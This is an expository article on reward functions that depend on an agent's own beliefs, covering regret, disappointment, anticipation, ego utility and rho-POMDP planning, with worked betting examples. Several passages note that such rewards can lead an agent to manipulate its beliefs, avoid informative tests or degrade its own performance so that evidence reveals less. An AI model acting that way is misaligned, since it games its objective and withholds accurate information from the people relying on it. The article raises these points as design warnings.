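# Reward functions that depend on an agent's own beliefs and predictions

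## What it means for a reward to depend on beliefs

A belief-dependent reward is a reward whose value for a given outcome changes with what someone believes. Suppose two people both end the evening having won nothing. One never expected to win. The other was playing poker for a million dollars and was nearly sure of winning, until the opponent drew one of the few cards that could save the hand. The outcome is the same for both, but only the poker player is disappointed. A reward that counts only money won is the same for both people, but one that also counts disappointment differs between them, so it can't be represented by a list that gives each outcome one fixed value.

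Economists use utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person, where engineers use reward, a number that a designer has an artificial agent maximise. In both fields, the agent is the person or machine that makes the choice. Both fields face the same problem when the number depends on the agent's own beliefs, as it can with regret, dread of a diagnosis, pride in one's own ability and pay for confident forecasts.

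Economists took up the idea to explain choices that standard decision theory could not. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), David Bell suggested that money alone may not fully describe an outcome, because a person may discover after choosing that another option would have been better. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a regret theory in the same year. Bell then addressed disappointment in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985), as did Loomes and Sugden in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty* (1986). In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti extended the idea to situations with several people, which they modeled as psychological games, where a player's utility depends on beliefs as well as on what the players do. Planning researchers reached a similar idea in 2010 while working on a different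 problem, how to plan for a machine whose whole task is to find something out. The standard model in their field is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues let the reward be any function of the agent's belief about that state, and called the extended model a rho-POMDP.

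### Two roles for a belief

The distinction is easy to miss because beliefs matter in ordinary decision theory too. We can treat a belief as a probability, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent thinks something is. The expected utility of an action is then the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. "Stay" pays 0.6 for certain. "Bet" pays 2 or 0 with equal chance, so 1 on average. If utility is the amount paid, the agent should bet, since 1 is more than 0.6. If the agent then comes to think the chance of winning is only 0.2, the bet is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the agent should stay. The new belief changes the choice by changing the weight on each outcome, but a payment of 2 is still worth 2 and a payment of 0 is still worth 0.

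Add disappointment and the same belief acquires a second role. Let the reward be the payment minus any shortfall from what the agent expected. An agent that bets at even odds expects 1, so if it loses, it falls short by 1 and its reward is −1. An agent that bets although it gives itself a chance of only 0.2 expects 0.4, and losing brings it −0.4. Both received nothing. In symbols, with *z* for an outcome and *p* for the agent's beliefs:

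- ordinary expected utility is the sum over *z* of *p*(*z*) × *u*(*z*);
- belief-dependent expected utility is the sum over *z* of *p*(*z*) × *u*(*z*, *p*).

In the second line, *p* appears both as a weight and inside the quantity it weights. In *Dynamic psychological games*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) make the same distinction between the "carriers of utility", meaning whatever utility attaches to, and the predictions a player uses to deal with uncertainty. They point out that in the general case a player's beliefs serve both purposes.

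One can test whether a reward depends on beliefs by holding the outcome fixed, changing the belief, and seeing whether the value of the outcome changes. A change in the agent's choices is not sufficient evidence, because beliefs also affect choices under ordinary expected utility. In Bell's examples, the amount of money stays the same but the satisfaction differs. He compared winning $10,000 as the top prize in a lottery with receiving it as the lowest prize, and he described an employee who gets a $5,000 bonus after expecting either no bonus or one of $10,000.

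A reward can be written as a function of an agent's belief without being belief-dependent. Araya-López and colleagues explain that the reward in an ordinary POMDP can be rewritten this way, but the resulting function is only the average of fixed rewards for each state, weighted by the probability of that state. In the betting example, an agent that puts probability *b* on winning has an expected payment of 2*b*, which is a straight line in *b*. By contrast, a reward for certainty could be 1 if the agent is sure that the bet will win or sure that it will lose, and 0 if it thinks the two equally likely. No fixed values for winning and losing can reproduce this, because both would have to be 1, and their weighted average would then also be 1 at even odds, where the reward should be 0.

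Even a reward that is a straight-line function of belief can encourage belief manipulation, which means acting to change one's own beliefs because the reward depends on them. Suppose a designer gives the agent a reward of 2*b*, where *b* is the probability the agent assigns to winning, instead of a reward of 2 when it actually wins. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, the two schemes give the same reward on average. They differ once the agent can raise *b* without raising its chance of winning, because only the first scheme rewards it for doing so.

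### How beliefs change, and what they can be about

Agents normally revise their beliefs on new evidence using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the probability of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a coin toss settles the bet, the coin already lies covered on the table, and an onlooker who has seen it reports the result correctly four times out of five. Just before the agent chooses, the onlooker tells it that the bet would win. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for winning and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for losing, so the new probability of winning is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The expected payment from betting rises from 1 to 1.6.

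Suppose the agent bets, then sees the coin and learns that it has lost. The result is 1 less than it expected under its initial belief, before it heard anything, and 1.6 less than it expected under its updated belief, when it chose. Under its terminal belief, after it has seen the coin, the shortfall is zero because it already knows it will get nothing. A reward based on getting "less than the agent expected" must therefore specify when the expectation is measured.

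Beliefs about oneself work somewhat differently. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) defines a plan as what an agent expects itself to do at each point where it has a choice, as distinct from what it then does. With even odds and no onlooker, an agent that plans to stay expects 0.6, and one that plans to bet expects 1. Either can still do the other thing, and the shortfall depends on which plan it had.

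| What happens | Shortfall if it planned to stay (expected 0.6) | Shortfall if it planned to bet (expected 1) |
|---|---|---|
| It stays and gets 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| It bets and gets 2 | 0 | 0 |
| It bets and gets 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The odds, the payments and the coin are the same in both columns, and only the agent's expectation of its own choice differs. A reward that depends on this expectation has own-plan dependence. The expectation that the agent compares the outcome with, 0.6 or 1, is the reference point. Own-plan dependence makes the best action harder to find, because a plan is only good if the agent still wants to carry it out once it expects to.

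With more than one person, there are also beliefs about beliefs. A first-order belief is about actions or events, and a second-order belief is about someone else's first-order beliefs. In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg give the example of a traveller who takes a taxi from a foreign airport and feels guilty if she tips less than the driver expects. If the guilt from each dollar of shortfall outweighs the value to her of keeping that dollar, she does best to tip exactly what she thinks he expects. She would feel no guilt about a $3 tip if the driver expected $3, but would feel guilty about the same $3 tip if he expected $8. She cannot see his expectation, so her choice depends on a second-order belief. If her utility depended only on how much money each person ends up with, her guess about his expectation would not affect the best tip.

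### Four questions to ask of any such reward

Anyone who writes or judges a belief-dependent reward has to determine whose belief it depends on, what the belief is about, when it is held, and how it enters the reward formula. Vague proposals usually leave at least one of these open, and the answers change what the agent has reason to do.

A reward can depend on the agent's own beliefs, as in disappointment, or on someone else's, as with the taxi passenger and the driver. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 paper, Eva is out of work, and her neighbour Fred, whose taxes help fund her benefits, judges her talent by how hard she looks for a job. Eva cares about his respect, so her reward depends on what he infers. The 1989 framework could not represent this because it let a player's utility depend only on that player's own beliefs. Guilt can be modelled as depending on the other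 person's expectation or on one's own estimate of it, and in the trust game that Battigalli and Dufwenberg analyse, both versions lead to the same behaviour. The difference can still matter to a designer, because an agent can influence its own beliefs by choosing what to look at, but can influence another's only through what the other sees or hears.

The belief may concern the world, such as a patient's belief about her illness or a robot's belief about where an object is. It may also concern the agent's own ability, as when someone values thinking well of their talent, or the agent's own choice, as in the table. Beliefs about the world are the easiest to handle, since an analyst can take the initial belief as given and update it with Bayes' rule. Beliefs about what people will do are different, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out in comparing psychological games with the older theory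 of games in which players are unsure of each other's abilities or tastes. In the older theory the relevant beliefs come from outside the model, but the analysis of a psychological game has to explain the beliefs along with the actions, so the value of an outcome is not known until the game has been solved.

The 1989 framework used only initial beliefs, those that players hold before play begins. These are enough for the taxi passenger, but some rewards depend on beliefs that players form during play. In another of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Cleo has just pushed Dan over. He wants to soak her with a bucket of water if he now thinks she meant to knock him down, but to forgive her if he thinks she was trying to hug him. He had no reason to consider either possibility before she moved.

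A reward can also depend on what the agent believes after its last choice. Suppose the agent stays, takes its 0.6, and somebody tosses the coin anyway. If the agent sees that the bet would have won, it knows it missed a further 1.4. If it does not see the coin, it can only guess. Its regret may well differ between these cases, even though the payment is 0.6 in both and there is nothing left to decide. If the agent always sees the coin, regret depends only on how the coin fell and what the agent chose. Beliefs matter when some of those facts stay hidden. Battigalli and Dufwenberg observe that what players learn at the end never affects the predictions of traditional game theory. Theorists therefore do not bother to specify it, but they have to when rewards depend on beliefs.

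The formula for disappointment can change whether betting or staying is the better plan. In Loomes and Sugden's version, a result that is worse than expected reduces utility, and a result that is better than expected, which they call elation, increases it. Other versions count only the shortfalls. If an agent plans to bet and does so, and both gains and shortfalls count at full weight, the +1 from winning and the −1 from losing cancel on average. The bet is then worth 1, the same as it would be without disappointment. If only shortfalls count, the agent loses a further 1 half of the time, so the bet is worth 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 that an agent gets by planning to stay and staying.

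## Writing down regret, disappointment, anticipation and self-assessment

Regret, disappointment, anticipation and self-assessment each add one term to an agent's payoff. The term for regret or disappointment measures a gap between the payoff and something the agent compares it with. The term for anticipation measures what the agent feels while it waits, and the term for self-assessment measures what the agent concludes about itself.

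### Regret

The 1982 theories of regret dealt with a choice between two options. They allowed for rejoicing when the chosen option turned out better, as well as regret when it turned out worse. John Quiggin (1994) extended regret to any number of options by comparing the result with the best one available. In the version of his formula that Battigalli and Dufwenberg give, the utility of taking action *a* when chance has produced state *s* is

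*v*(*a*, *s*) − *f*(*M*(*s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*)).

Here *v*(*a*, *s*) is the value to the agent of the outcome of action *a* in state *s*, ignoring the alternatives. Loomes and Sugden called this "choiceless utility". *M*(*s*) is the highest value that any available action would have brought in that state. The function *f* converts the gap between *M*(*s*) and *v*(*a*, *s*) into regret, which grows with the gap. No outcome can be better than the best available one, so this version cannot represent rejoicing.

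In the example of the bet at even odds, let *v* be the payment and let regret be a weight *r* times the gap. Suppose the agent always sees how the coin fell. If the bet would have won, staying misses 1.4. If it would have lost, betting misses 0.6. Each happens half the time, so on average:

- betting is worth 1 − 0.3*r*;
- staying is worth 0.6 − 0.7*r*.

The agent should bet however large *r* is. The average of *M*(*s*) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so subtracting a constant multiple of the gap never changes which action is best. For regret to change a choice here, *f* must be nonlinear. Suppose regret is *r* times the square of the gap, and a safer bet pays 0.7 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. That bet is worth 0.63 − 0.036*r* and staying is worth 0.6 − 0.009*r*. Once *r* exceeds about 1.1, the agent stays, giving up a slightly higher average payoff to avoid the chance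 of a large regret.

A bent regret function can also make choices between pairs of options go round in a circle. Take three options and three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Option B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Option C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

When the agent compares A and B, A falls short by 1 in two states and B falls short by 2 in one. The squared gaps total 2 for A and 4 for B, so the agent picks A. By the same arithmetic, it picks B over C and C over A. A trader could then seemingly charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had no money left. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, answer this objection by generalising the theory to larger sets of options, so that the agent does not cycle endlessly. Under Quiggin's formula, an agent that treats all three options as available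 compares each with a best result of 3 in every state and is indifferent between them. Anyone who specifies a regret term therefore has to list which options count as available, because an option the agent never picks can still raise *M*(*s*).

As long as the agent always sees the coin, regret is an ordinary utility. If it stays and nobody shows it the coin, the designer has to choose a rule for results the agent never sees:

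- If unseen results cause no regret, staying is worth 0.6. Betting is still worth 1 − 0.3*r*, because a bettor learns the result from its payment. Staying becomes the better choice once *r* exceeds 4/3.
- If the agent imagines each result and weights the regret by its probability, staying is worth 0.6 − 0.7*r*, as before, and the agent bets.
- If the agent compares its 0.6 with the bet's average payment of 1, staying is worth 0.6 − 0.4*r*, and the agent again bets.

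Of the three rules, only the one that weights each imagined result by its probability makes the reward linear in the agent's belief, and therefore just an average of two fixed rewards. The rule that ignores unseen results also gives an agent that has stayed a reason not to look at the coin.

When other people are involved, the missing fact may be a choice that someone never had to make. In a game used by Battigalli and Dufwenberg, one player can stay or reach. If he reaches, a second player decides whether he gets 1 or 9. If he stays, she never decides, so he could see everything that happened and still not know what he missed. How much he regrets staying depends on how likely he thinks it is that she would have left him with 1.

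### "Regret" as a measure of learning

Researchers who study learning algorithms also use "regret" for a score that an analyst calculates to judge an agent. This score need not be part of the agent's reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay on agents that cannot observe their reward directly, defines Bayesian regret as the expected utility of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start, minus the learning agent's expected utility.

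The comparison also differs, because regret in the learning sense is measured against a reference agent that knows the odds but not how each toss will fall. Suppose the agent knows the coin is fair, bets and loses. Its regret in the learning sense is zero, because the reference agent would have bet too, but its regret in Bell's sense is 0.6. If the agent had wrongly thought the coin was biased against it and stayed, it would have fallen 0.4 short of the reference agent on average, whatever the result of that toss.

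The essay shows that when a designer replaces a hidden reward with the agent's own estimate of it, expected utility stays the same but Bayesian regret can change. It describes an environment with two possible versions that look identical to the agent but call for opposite actions. If both versions are equally likely, and the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the agent averages 0.5 and the reference agent 1, so regret is 0.5 per step. When the reward is instead the agent's estimate, both actions earn 0.5 in either version. The reference agent can then do no better than the learning agent, so regret falls to zero even though the learning agent has learned nothing.

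### Disappointment

For an agent that receives *x* and dislikes disappointment, Battigalli and Dufwenberg write utility as

*x* − *d* × max(0, *E* − (*x* + *k*)).

*E* is the average payment the agent expected, given its beliefs about chance and about its own choice. The weight *d* is the penalty for each unit of shortfall, and *k* is the amount of shortfall that carries no penalty. Setting *d* = 1 and *k* = 0 gives the simple version from the betting example. With *k* = 0.5 instead, a bettor that expected 1 and is paid nothing gets a reward of −0.5.

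Elation can be included by adding a weight *e* times any amount by which the payment exceeds *E*. If the agent's expectations are accurate and *k* is zero, its average gain equals its average shortfall. The option is then worth its average payment minus (*d* − *e*) times the average shortfall, so equal weights cancel and have no effect on choice. Loomes and Sugden wanted their 1986 theory to explain choices that break the rules of expected utility, which equal, constant weights could not do.

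*E* can be measured in utility instead of money. Chauveau and Nalpas, in *A Theory of Disappointment*, use the lottery's expected utility as the reference point. Suppose a lottery pays 0, 1 or 4 with equal chance, and the agent's utility for money is its square root. The average payment is about 1.67, so winning 1 is a disappointment if *E* is measured in money. It is not a disappointment if *E* is measured in utility, because the average utility is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1, the same as the utility of winning 1.

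The theories also differ over when the agent forms *E*. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use the expectation that goes with the agent's plan before it acts, which gives the reward own-plan dependence. In Bell's and in Loomes and Sugden's theories, the reference point depends on the choice the agent actually makes. An agent that plans to bet and then stays gets 0.6, which is less than it expected under its plan but equal to what it expects from staying. When the reference point depends on the choice, one can value each option separately. Without elation or an allowance, the bet is worth 1 − 0.5*d* and staying is worth 0.6, so the agent stays once *d* exceeds 0.8.

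### Turning down a free chance of more

A strong enough dislike of disappointment can make an agent refuse a lottery that cannot leave it with less money. An agent might have to choose between a sure payment of *x* and a lottery with an even chance of *x* or 2*x*. The lottery never pays less than the sure payment and sometimes pays more, so it dominates the sure payment. But an agent that takes the lottery expects 1.5*x*, and half the time it gets 0.5*x* less than that. With no elation or allowance, the lottery is worth 1.5*x* − 0.25*dx*, which is less than *x* when *d* is greater than 2.

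Battigalli and Dufwenberg use this lottery to illustrate the problem, but they say the agent prefers the sure payment when the weight *d* is greater than 1. Under their formula, if the agent gets the extra payment with probability *p*, *d* must exceed 1/(1 − *p*). That threshold is 2 for an even chance and about 1.01 for a chance of one in a hundred, so a weight just over 1 is enough if the extra payment is unlikely. An agent with *d* = 1.5 would accept the even chance and turn down the one-in-a-hundred chance.

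Some people may give up a possible benefit because they would rather not get their hopes up. In an artificial agent, the same behavior would usually come from a mistake in the reward, since the agent would be protecting itself from a feeling that the designer wrote in.

Faruk Gul's 1991 axioms, the conditions he places on an agent's preferences, exclude this behaviour. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, note that one can read Gul's model as taking the lottery's certainty equivalent as the reference point. This is the sure payment that the agent would find exactly as good as the lottery. If payments count at face value, the lottery's value *V* is its average payment minus a weight *β* times the average shortfall below *V* itself. For the even chance of *x* or 2*x*:

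*V* = 1.5*x* − *β* × 0.5 × (*V* − *x*), which gives *V* = *x* × (3 + *β*)/(2 + *β*).

The result is more than *x* for every positive *β*. It is 1.25*x* when *β* = 2 and about 1.08*x* when *β* = 10. As the agent's dislike of disappointment grows, the lottery's value falls and the reference point falls with it, so receiving *x* disappoints the agent less. The lottery therefore never becomes worse than the sure payment. In *Disappointment Models*, Chauveau and Nalpas (2010) later built a theory that includes Gul's model, Loomes and Sugden's model and ordinary expected utility as special cases.

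### Gains and losses against everything the agent expected

Kőszegi and Rabin set out to give a general account of loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains. Their formula for getting *c* when the reference is *r* (here an outcome, no longer the weight on regret) is

*u*(*c* | *r*) = *m*(*c*) + *μ*(*m*(*c*) − *m*(*r*)).

The function *m* is consumption utility, the value of the outcome itself. The function *μ* converts a difference in that value into a feeling of gain or loss. It rises with the difference and is steeper for losses than for gains. In the full model, each additional unit of difference also adds less than the one before, so the first dollar lost hurts more than the hundredth.

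The reference is usually a set of possible outcomes with probabilities. Kőszegi and Rabin compare the actual outcome with each of them and average the results. In their example, a person expects a gamble between $0 and $100 but receives $50. This equals the gamble's average, so it would be neutral under simple disappointment. In their model, it is a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100, and the overall effect is unpleasant because losses weigh more. They say they know of no evidence on whether people in this position feel the loss more strongly than the relief.

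They contrast this with a 2003 model by Sugden, which compares the outcome only with what the reference gamble would have paid in the same state. The table applies the alternatives to an agent that expected to bet, with *m* equal to the payment and weights of 1 on gains and 2 on losses. It shows only the gain or loss term.

| The agent compares its payment with | It bets and wins | It bets and loses | It stays instead |
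|---|---|---|---|
| The average payment it expected | +1 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Each payment it thought possible | +1 | −2 | −1.1 |
| What the bet would have paid on the same toss | 0 | 0 | −2.8 if the bet would have won, +0.6 if it would have lost |

For a bet with two results, comparing what the agent gets with the average gives the same numbers as comparing it with each possible payment. The two methods give different numbers when the agent gets an amount between the two results, as it does by staying. With the same-toss comparison, an agent that carries out its plan feels no gain or loss, even when it loses the bet. The term is then more like regret about departing from the plan than like disappointment.

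Kőszegi and Rabin base the reference point on the person's recent expectations, meaning those she held between first focusing on the decision and shortly before the outcome. Someone who has long expected $100 may learn five minutes before it is due that it will not arrive. She updates her belief at once, but five minutes later she still counts the missing money as a loss. A program that calculates this reward must therefore store the old belief. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that deciding which expectations count as recent takes judgement.

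Their formula also counts gains and losses separately for each good. Suppose a shopper who expected to buy nothing pays $50 for shoes worth $50 to her. She breaks even overall, but with the weights from the table she gains 50 in shoes and loses 100 in money, so the purchase feels like a loss of 50. If she had expected the purchase, neither the shoes nor the payment would count as a gain or a loss. A designer whose reward has several components has to decide whether to add them up before or after comparing them with expectations.

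If *μ* is curved so that large differences count for proportionally less, changing the units of *m*, for example by multiplying every value by ten, can change which option the agent prefers. This never happens under ordinary expected utility. Kőszegi and Rabin also prove that, for a fixed outcome, a lower reference point never makes the person worse off, so an agent that can influence its own expectations has a reason to keep them low.

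### Anticipation

Anticipatory utility is pleasure or distress that the agent feels before it knows the outcome. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2001) model anxiety this way, building on work by David Kreps and Evan Porteus (1978) about preferences over when uncertainty ends. The agent acts in a first period, and chance settles the outcome in a second. In the form that Battigalli and Dufwenberg present, total utility is

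*q* × mean − *w* × variance + *v*(*x*).

The mean and variance describe the agent's belief about its payment after it acts but before it learns the result. Variance is the average squared distance between the payment and its mean, and it measures how unsure the agent is. The weights *q* and *w* apply to pleasant expectation and anxiety, respectively, and *v*(*x*) is the value of the payment when it comes.

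With *v*(*x*) equal to the payment, the bet has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it is worth 1 + *q* − *w*. Staying carries no uncertainty and is worth 0.6 + 0.6*q*. The agent stays if *w* exceeds 0.4 + 0.4*q*. Caplin and Leahy used the same reasoning to help explain why investors accept low returns on safe assets, which also give them peace of mind, and demand much higher returns on shares.

Ordinary risk aversion can also make the agent stay, but it gives the agent no reason to care when news arrives. Suppose the agent has already bet, and an onlooker who is right four times out of five then reports the result. The agent's probability of winning becomes 0.8 or 0.2, and in both cases the variance falls from 1 to 0.64. The mean becomes 1.6 or 0.4, which still averages 1. Hearing the report is therefore worth 0.36*w* to the agent, even though the report cannot change what the bet pays.

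If *b* is the probability of winning, the variance is 4*b*(1 − *b*). It is zero when the agent is certain either way and highest at even odds, so it cannot be an average of fixed rewards. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty common in planning research, has a similar shape. The mean is 2*b*, a straight line that rises with *b*, so that part of the reward encourages belief manipulation.

The variance term can also make the agent turn down a free chance to win something. Suppose an agent with *w* = 0.5 and *q* = 0 is offered a free ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1. The mean is 1 and the variance is 9, so the agent values the ticket at 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.5 and refuses it. Variance is also in squared units, so changing the payments from dollars to cents multiplies the mean by 100 and the variance by 10,000, and *w* has to change to keep the same behaviour.

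Caplin and Leahy mention that their theory can also represent suspense, the pleasure people take in uncertainty just before they find out. In a 2004 paper they study a case where the person who chooses is not the anxious one. A caring doctor decides whether to tell an anxious patient what the doctor knows, so the doctor's utility depends on the patient's beliefs. If the agent still has a choice to make during the wait, its forecast of the payment takes its own plan into account.

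### Self-assessment

Ego utility rises with the agent's estimate of its own ability or worth. Battigalli and Dufwenberg write it as

payment + *g*(estimate of ability after the evidence).

The agent is uncertain about its ability. It starts with a belief about that ability and updates it after seeing an outcome, such as a test score. The estimate is the average of the updated belief, and *g* increases with the estimate. True ability may also affect the payment, since able people often earn more, but *g* depends only on the agent's own estimate. If *g* depended on an observer's estimate instead, the same term would describe a concern for reputation.

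The shape of *g* determines whether the agent wants evidence. Let ability be 1 or 0 with equal chance, so that the estimate starts at 0.5, and let a test be right four times out of five. After the test the estimate is 0.8 or 0.2, each half the time. With Bayesian updating, the possible estimates always average to the starting one, so the agent is indifferent to the test if *g* is a straight line. If *g* is the square root, its value is about 0.71 without the test and about 0.67 on average with it, so the agent would give up some other reward to avoid the test. If *g* is the square, its value is 0.25 without the test and 0.34 on average with it, so the agent would give up some other reward to take it. An agent with a *g* like the square root may even damage its own performance so that the result reveals less.

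Because *g* uses only the average, a person who is sure she is mediocre can get the same ego utility as one who thinks she is either brilliant or hopeless. A designer could distinguish them by basing the term on the probability that ability exceeds some standard, but then evidence that changes the estimate of ability without changing that probability would not affect the term.

### Answers to the four questions

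The table gives the answers for each term in its basic form, where the person who chooses is also the one whose beliefs count.

| Term | Whose belief | About what | When the agent holds it | How it enters the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, all results shown | Nobody's | Nothing: the facts settle the gap | Does not apply | An increasing function of the gap to the best available result, subtracted from the value of the payment |
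| Regret, some results hidden | The agent's | What other options would have brought | After the outcome | The same, with an estimated gap or a rule for unseen results |
| Disappointment | The agent's | Its payment, including the effect of its own choice | Before it acts, or once it has committed to a choice | A weight times the shortfall from the expected payment, subtracted |
| Gain-loss utility | The agent's | Every outcome it thought possible, including the effect of its own choice | In the recent past, before the outcome | Gains and losses against each expected outcome, averaged, with losses weighing more |
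| Anxiety | The agent's | Its future payment | After it acts and before it learns the result | A weight times the variance, subtracted, and a weight times the mean, added |
| Ego utility | The agent's | Its own ability or worth | After the evidence | An increasing function of the estimate, added |

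## Planning when the reward depends on beliefs about the world

Whether an agent with ego utility should take a test of its ability depends on how the test could change its beliefs. Planning researchers study such choices using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). These beliefs are about facts, such as where an object is or how able the agent is, and don't include the agent's expectations of its own choices.

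### Treating the belief as the state

At each step of a POMDP, the world is in a state *s* that the agent cannot see directly. The agent takes an action *a* and earns a reward *r*(*s*, *a*). The world then moves to a state *s*′ with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and the agent receives an observation *o* with probability *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*). The agent's belief *b* gives a probability to every state, and Bayes' rule turns it into a new belief:

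*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × [sum over *s* of *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *b*(*s*)] / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*).

The sum in brackets is the agent's prediction of where the world has moved, and the rest of the formula is the usual multiplying and rescaling. The covered coin never moves, so only the onlooker's report changes the agent's belief, from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2.

An agent could keep a full record of everything it has done and seen, but the record would grow without limit. The belief contains everything in that record that bears on the future. A planner can therefore treat the belief itself as the state of a new problem, which the agent sees completely. With *n* steps left, the value of a belief is

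*V*ₙ(*b*) = the maximum over *a* of [*ρ*(*b*, *a*) + *γ* × the sum over *o* of Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) × *V*ₙ₋₁(*b*′)].

Here *ρ*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward, and *γ* is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In an ordinary POMDP, *ρ*(*b*, *a*) is the average of *r*(*s*, *a*) over states, weighted by *b*.

Ordinary rewards already give information some value. Suppose an agent must choose now between staying, which gives 0.6, and betting, which gives an expected 2*b, where b is its probability of winning. At even odds it bets and expects 1. If it hears the report first, its probability of winning becomes 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chance. It bets at 0.8, expecting 1.6, and stays at 0.2, getting 0.6, for an average of 1.1. The report is worth 0.1 because it may change the agent's choice. An agent that puts 0.9 on winning would bet whatever the onlooker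 said, so the report is worth nothing.

### What the rho-POMDP adds

The rho-POMDP keeps the states, actions, observations and updates, but lets *ρ*(*b*, *a*) be any function of the belief. Araya-López and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a hidden object. An agent that has searched every location but one knows where the object is without having seen it. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot reflect this knowledge, because the state and action could be the same if the agent had not searched the other locations. The designer could put the whole search history into the state, but the number of states would grow enormously.

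They also consider the objection that information is always a means to an end, so a well-specified problem should reward that end instead. They reply that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use, as in surveillance or exploration, where nobody knows in advance what the agent will find. In *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020), Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues add that someone outside the model often decides what to do with the information. For example, a robot may detect suspicious activity and leave its human users to decide how to respond.

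Before using the extended model, a designer should check whether the reward needs it by writing down, for each state, the reward the agent would get if it were certain of being in that state. If the reward at every other belief is the average of those values, weighted by the probabilities, then the reward is linear in the belief, and the values form an ordinary reward *r*(*s*, *a*) that leads to the same plans. In the anxiety formula, the mean is linear in the belief, but the variance is not. The check assumes that only evidence changes the agent's beliefs.

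### Why curvature matters

A Bayesian agent cannot expect evidence to move its belief in a particular direction. For any state *s*, the average of its future probability over all possible observations is

sum over *o* of Pr(*o*) × Pr(*s* | *o*) = sum over *o* of Pr(*s* and *o*) = Pr(*s*).

If the world changes between observations, the average equals the belief the agent would have reached by predicting the change without looking.

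Evidence therefore spreads beliefs out around an unchanged average. This spread doesn't affect the expected value of a linear reward. By Jensen's inequality, it raises the expected value of a convex reward, whose graph curves upward, and lowers that of a concave reward, whose graph curves downward.

Suppose an agent gives probability *p* = 0.5 to "I am able", and someone offers it a free test that will show for certain whether this is true. After the test, *p* will be 1 or 0, each with probability 0.5. If the reward is the square root of *p*, declining the test gives a reward of 0.707 and taking it gives an average of 0.5. If the reward is *p* squared, declining gives 0.25 and taking it gives an average of 0.5. The table also shows the weaker test from the discussion of ego utility.

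| Reward | No test | Test that is right four times out of five | Decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square root of *p* | 0.707 | 0.671 | 0.5 |
| *p* squared | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.5 |

The agent with the square-root reward loses more from the better test, because better evidence spreads its beliefs further. It also loses more if the reward arrives at every step. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no final step, the weights on the steps add up to 20, so a loss of 0.207 per step comes to about 4.1. A designer who judged the term from a single step would badly underestimate how hard the agent would try to avoid the test.

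An agent with a concave term may still seek information if it has other uses. Suppose the agent can enter a contest that gives a reward of *k* if it is able and −*k* if it is not. Without the test, entering gives an average reward of 0. With the test, the agent enters only if it is able, so the average reward is *k*/2. An agent with the square-root reward therefore takes the test when *k* is greater than about 0.41.

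A reward can also curve upward at some beliefs and downward at others. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning (Revised version)*, describe an agent that monitors a museum and earns a reward when its highest probability for a visitor's location exceeds a set level. Suppose there are two rooms, the level is 0.9, and the sensor is right 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, two readings that agree raise the agent's highest probability to 0.94, which earns the reward. If only its final belief counts, the agent should then refuse a third reading, even one that carries no penalty, because that reading would disagree with the first two about 24% of the time and lower the probability to 0.8. This reward is therefore wrong for a designer who wants the agent to keep checking.

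### Why backward planning still works

The usual way to solve such problems is dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works backward. It still works with a curved reward because, as Thomas and colleagues note, each history of actions and observations corresponds to a single belief. An agent that has heard the onlooker predict a win has a belief of 0.8 whether it plans to bet or to stay. The planner can therefore calculate the reward at any point without knowing the rest of the plan.

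Suppose each reading in the museum reduces the reward by 0.1, the agent can take at most two, and it receives a reward of 1 for ending with confidence above 0.9. After one reading its confidence is 0.8, and a second will agree with the first with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The expected value of taking the second reading is then 0.68 − 0.1 = 0.58, so the expected value of taking the first is 0.58 − 0.1 = 0.48. An agent that looked only one step ahead would never take the first reading, because a single reading reduces the reward by 0.1 and cannot raise its confidence above 0.9. Satsangi and colleagues say that looking one step ahead is typically enough when the hidden state never changes and the aim is to reduce uncertainty. The museum example is an exception because the agent gets no reward for increasing its confidence unless it passes 0.9.

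A reward that compares two successive beliefs has the form *ρ*(*b*, *a*, *b*′). A planner can handle the older expectations in Kőszegi and Rabin's model by adding them to the state. Storing beliefs does not help when the reward depends on the agent's plan, because the same actions and observations can then earn different rewards under different plans, as in the earlier table of shortfalls.

### Convex rewards and paid predictions

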